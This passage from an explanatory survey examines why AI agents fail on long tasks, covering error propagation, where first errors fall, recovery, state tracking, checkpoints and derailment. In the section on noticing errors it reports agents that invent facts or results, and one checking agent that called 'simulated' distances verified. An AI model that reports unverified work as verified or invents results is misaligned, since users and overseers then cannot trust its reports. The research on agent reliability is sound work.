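The three kinds of error made up 52% of wrong answers for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Kimi K2.6. The rest were ordinary mistakes in coding, statistics, planning or following instructions. Passing on an earlier error was the most common of the three, and selecting the wrong state also accounted for a substantial share. Forgetting was the rarest, so a model that can read more text at once would fix only a small part of the problem. OpenAI's coding agent Codex labelled the errors, and its labels agreed well with those of human checkers (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

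Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of an analysis. Much of this drop could occur without the model getting worse at its work. The benchmark marks each answer against a fixed reference, so one wrong definition at turn 5 makes every later answer that uses it wrong. Agents also did best when a request set up a new state and worse when it changed a state or returned to an earlier one. Requests to return to an earlier state can't come at the start of an analysis, so they could also contribute to the drop.

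*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of a growing history from the effect of earlier mistakes. The method scores each tool call twice, once after a correct history and once after the model's own history. Any decline in the first score as the history grows comes from its length, and the gap between the two scores comes from earlier mistakes.

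The agents also took fewer actions per request as an analysis went on, by about four on average. Xu and colleagues suggest that they checked less and relied more on variables they had already created, which would make an early mistake harder to notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took more than twice as many actions as GPT-5.4 but scored slightly lower. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since.

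### Where the first error falls

For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models, from the small Qwen3 4B to GPT-5. In information search tasks, many of the first errors came at step one, often because the agent wrote an invalid tool call or had no workable search plan. In long conversations with a simulated customer, first errors tended to come later, when the agent broke a company policy or misread a new request.

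Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failed runs. They had Claude read 95 of them, taken from collections published in 2025, in full and trace each failure to its origin. In the 88 runs from the larger collection, the first error that led to the failure came a median of 18% of the way through, and about two thirds of the run passed before the failure became visible. Across all 95, the most common origin was a bad decision despite adequate information (42%), followed by an invented fact or result (26%).

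People had already marked the decisive mistake in each of those 88 runs. Claude chose the same step in 40 of them, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Some of the disagreement comes from the question itself, because an agent can write a wrong assumption into its plan and act on it only later, and either step could count as the decisive mistake. The exact positions of the mistakes are still uncertain, but Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

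An early choice can matter more than the steps that follow it. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered questions by following links through a network of facts. When it picked the most promising link at each step, it usually left the correct path within the first few choices and rarely got back. Simulating a few steps ahead before choosing delayed the first error. When the first link was forced to be correct, the different ways of choosing links performed equally well. The model is small and dates from 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents.

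### Noticing an error and recovering

In 68 of the 95 failed runs, evidence in the record contradicted the mistake before the run ended. The agents acted on it in only seven of these runs. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms concerned as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the wrong belief or plan. Often the agent changed its next action while keeping the belief that caused the problem. These numbers are weak evidence of how often agents recover, because the collection includes only failed runs, and a run that recovers usually succeeds.

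Two studies give a better picture because they also cover successful runs. *ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered from errors that the environment reported, though often after a lot of trial and error. They did much worse when nothing signalled a problem, and they overlooked details from instructions they had read long before. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools. The agents that recovered used new observations to revise their reasoning, and making more calls alone did not help.

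Errors that produce a message are therefore much easier to handle than silent ones. Asking another model to look for silent errors helps only partly. In Fan and colleagues' test, the best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, gave 81.6% of steps the same label people had, but it correctly located the first error in only 65.8% of runs. The 65.8% includes runs with no errors, where the model only had to report that nothing was wrong. Models also tended to label bad steps as good. Stronger models have come out since, but nobody has reported their results on this test.

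Imperfect labels can still be useful. Fan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning choose among eight attempts at each question in GAIA, a set of research tasks. It picked a correct attempt 56.6% of the time when it judged only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 64.2% when it also used its labels for the individual steps. At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 77.4% of the questions.

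### 196 calls in a row

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, removed nearly all the planning to see whether a model can carry an exact state through a long series of tool calls. Their task was MD5, a standard calculation that turns a text into a 32-character code. It keeps four numbers, a, b, c and d, and updates them in 64 rounds. In each round, the model calls one tool for the round's constants, one to combine three of the numbers and one to produce a new number. It then has to move the others along by itself. With small made-up values, one update looks like this:

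| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 11 | 22 | 33 | 44 |
| After a round that produces 95 | 44 | 95 | 22 | 33 |

The numbers have up to ten digits. The calculation takes 196 calls, including two at the start and two at the end, and a single wrong digit makes the result wrong. The tools did the arithmetic correctly, so any error came from the model, gpt-oss-120b.

Of 105 sessions with one provider, 34 produced a final code, and 21 of those codes were correct. The success rate was 62% for finished sessions and 20% for all sessions. The 20% figure is too low because the researchers aborted some sessions during development, but the 62% figure excludes every run in which the model gave up or repeated steps without making progress. By the compounding formula, a 62% success rate over 196 calls corresponds to about one error in 400 calls.

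The most common error was in moving the four numbers along. Seven long runs also skipped from round 39 to round 48, which no successful run did. The rounds look almost identical, so the model may lose its place among them, as CWM did in programs with many similar lines.

The biggest factor was whether the harness showed the model its own earlier reasoning on each turn. Without that reasoning, runs usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text in the model's ordinary messages instead of its dedicated reasoning channel did not help. The four numbers were still visible in the tool calls and results, so the model had probably lost track of where it was in the procedure.

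In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the tools and did the arithmetic, making three attempts at each operation and taking a vote. The pair could still compute correct codes. When a run failed, the cause was usually an error in carrying the numbers forward, and correcting the arithmetic did not fix it. Pai and Xian tested only one model in the controlling role. An agent with a programming tool would not need to track the four numbers itself, since a short loop could do so without error.

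### Rewriting half a million lines

These results seem hard to reconcile with what agents did on much larger jobs in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

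A large project isn't necessarily a long chain of dependent steps. A programmer can translate many of the files in a program separately, and a mistake in one won't necessarily affect the others. In the MD5 task, by contrast, each call depends on the previous one, and in LongDS-Bench a wrong definition carries over into later answers.

In a rewrite, the old program also shows what each part should do, and its tests can often run on the new version. The Rust compiler rejects programs with mismatched data types or certain kinds of unsafe memory use, and its error message gives the line. Many mistakes that would otherwise be silent therefore become visible errors, which *ASIWorld* found agents can usually fix. An agent in LongDS-Bench gets an error message when its code crashes, but not when it uses the wrong version of a score.

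The rewrites also had newer models and an experienced engineer who could step in. They don't show how often such projects work, because they are individual successes and people are less likely to write about rewrites they abandoned. But they show that an agent can finish very long work despite tracking errors if it can find and repair them along the way.

### Reading the state instead of remembering it

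Agents can use tests and compilers to check whether the current state is acceptable, and files to keep that state available. Keeping track of state outside the model can make a large difference. Serval's small Qwen model, for example, stopped losing count once a program restated the correct count before each record. *ASIWorld* likewise suggests that explicit progress counters kept agents on track during long loops. The agents tended to overlook small tasks that came after the loop and had no counter.

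*StateAct* (2026) measured a related effect in agents that operate a computer. Its main agent reads and changes files through code where it can, instead of looking at the screen and clicking. To add events to a calendar, for example, the agent writes the calendar file directly and then has a second agent check the result on screen. Removing this ability lowered the average score from 61.6% to 51.3%, more than removing any other part of the system. Reading exact values from a file probably explains some of the gain, but writing a file is also easier than clicking through menus, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

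A saved record helps only if it is correct. In 74 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the agents kept a wrong belief or plan and used it again. Files can preserve invented facts as well as real ones, so in its analysis Claude most often named a source rule as the most direct safeguard, under which an agent must record where any claim it stores came from.

Xu and colleagues tested what happens when an agent loses its stored variables partway through an analysis and has to rebuild them from the conversation. They grouped the analyses by how accurate the agent had been on the later requests without a reset. Resetting slightly helped the analyses with low or medium accuracy and considerably harmed those with high accuracy. They conclude that a reset can remove errors but also discards good work.

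Some of this pattern would appear even if resetting did nothing. An analysis that scored very low, partly through bad luck, will tend to score higher on a second attempt, and one that scored very high will tend to score lower. The harm to strong cases is large enough that losing good variables probably matters. The small gain in weak cases is less convincing evidence that resetting helps.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the state that an agent can return to. Claude judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. Tests could have caught the problem in 20 runs, checking the agent's beliefs against the actual files or web pages could have caught it in 41, and an independent judge who read the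 ignored evidence could have caught it in 70. These figures are informed guesses, because nobody reran the agents with these safeguards. The tasks were also mostly questions to answer, where there is often nothing to test, unlike in a rewrite.

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint doesn't undo what it has done elsewhere, so it would not have given the renamed chat account its old name. Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite work showing that a restored agent can repeat a payment it has already made. The agent needs a record of its outside actions that survives the restore, and ideally a way to reverse them. It is an open question what else a checkpoint should contain. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the full text of the session, a summary of it and an explicit plan as candidates.

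### Steady decay or sudden derailment

*The Horizon Gap* proposes that on long runs, an agent tends either to stay on course or to derail and not recover. If this is right, it makes little sense to describe an agent as getting gradually worse with every step.

Average success rates can't show whether agents lose track of their work gradually or suddenly. If an agent makes no mistakes until it derails, and has a 2% chance of derailing at each step, the share of runs still on course falls smoothly, from 82% after 10 steps to 36% after 50 and 13% after 100, even though each run fails suddenly. Pass-or-fail scoring can instead make a gradual decline look sudden, because it sorts every run into two groups however the run went.

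In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) combined growing numbers of subtasks into one task, using websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. The success rates of GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites and later with operating systems and databases. If the chance of error at each step were constant, success would fall fastest at the start, so the risk seems to have grown with length. The researchers describe the drop as a change from recoverable slips to derailment, but they build this change into their definition of a breaking point. Their main breakdown of failure types can't confirm the change because it combines short and long tasks.

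*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review, also suggests that as tasks get longer, the share of error-free runs falls faster than a constant error rate predicts, because agents seldom detect and undo early mistakes. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *APIFlow-Bench*, which tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on jobs such as renewing an expired login and fetching a reading from a web service. The models succeeded on 93% of single subtasks and 74% of chains of 20 subtasks. If errors on the subtasks were independent, they would have succeeded on only 41% of the chains.

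Some of the difference comes from the grading, which covers only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depends on. Successful runs on the 20-step chains made a median of 14 calls, so agents could evidently skip part of the work.

The failures were also spread very unevenly across services. The 74% is an average over nine simulated web services, excluding those where no model passed many of the longer chains. In two of the nine, the models succeeded only 4% and 18% of the time, which accounts for 169 of the 219 failures. In the other seven, they succeeded in about 92% of runs, nearly the same as on single subtasks, so length by itself made very little difference there. In all but two of the 169 failures, the agent brought the web service and its own files to the right state but then gave a final answer with a wrong or missing part. When nearly every model fails at the same point, the instructions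 or the grading may be partly to blame.

Similarly, the strongest models mostly succeed or fail consistently on a given task. Wan and colleagues ran every task five times. These models succeeded in about 88% of attempts on average, and the share of tasks they got right all five times was only 2 to 4 percentage points lower. If their failures had been random, they would have got only about 53% of the tasks right every time. GPT-5.4 mini was much less consistent. It succeeded in 68.5% of attempts and solved at least 85% of the tasks at least once, but got only 42.2% right all five times.

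Individual runs don't always end at one extreme, though. LongDS-Bench marks every request separately, and in some of its analyses between 30% and 70% of the later answers were right. An agent that has one definition wrong can still correctly answer every question that doesn't use it. The term "derailment" fits better for tasks like MD5, where every later step depends on the current one, and for runs like the Alex Turner case, where the agent stops doing anything useful.

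After a failure, GPT-5.4 mini will often succeed if it starts again, provided the first attempt made no changes it can't undo. The strongest models tend to fail on the same tasks each time, so a clearer instruction or a check on the final answer is more likely to help than another attempt.
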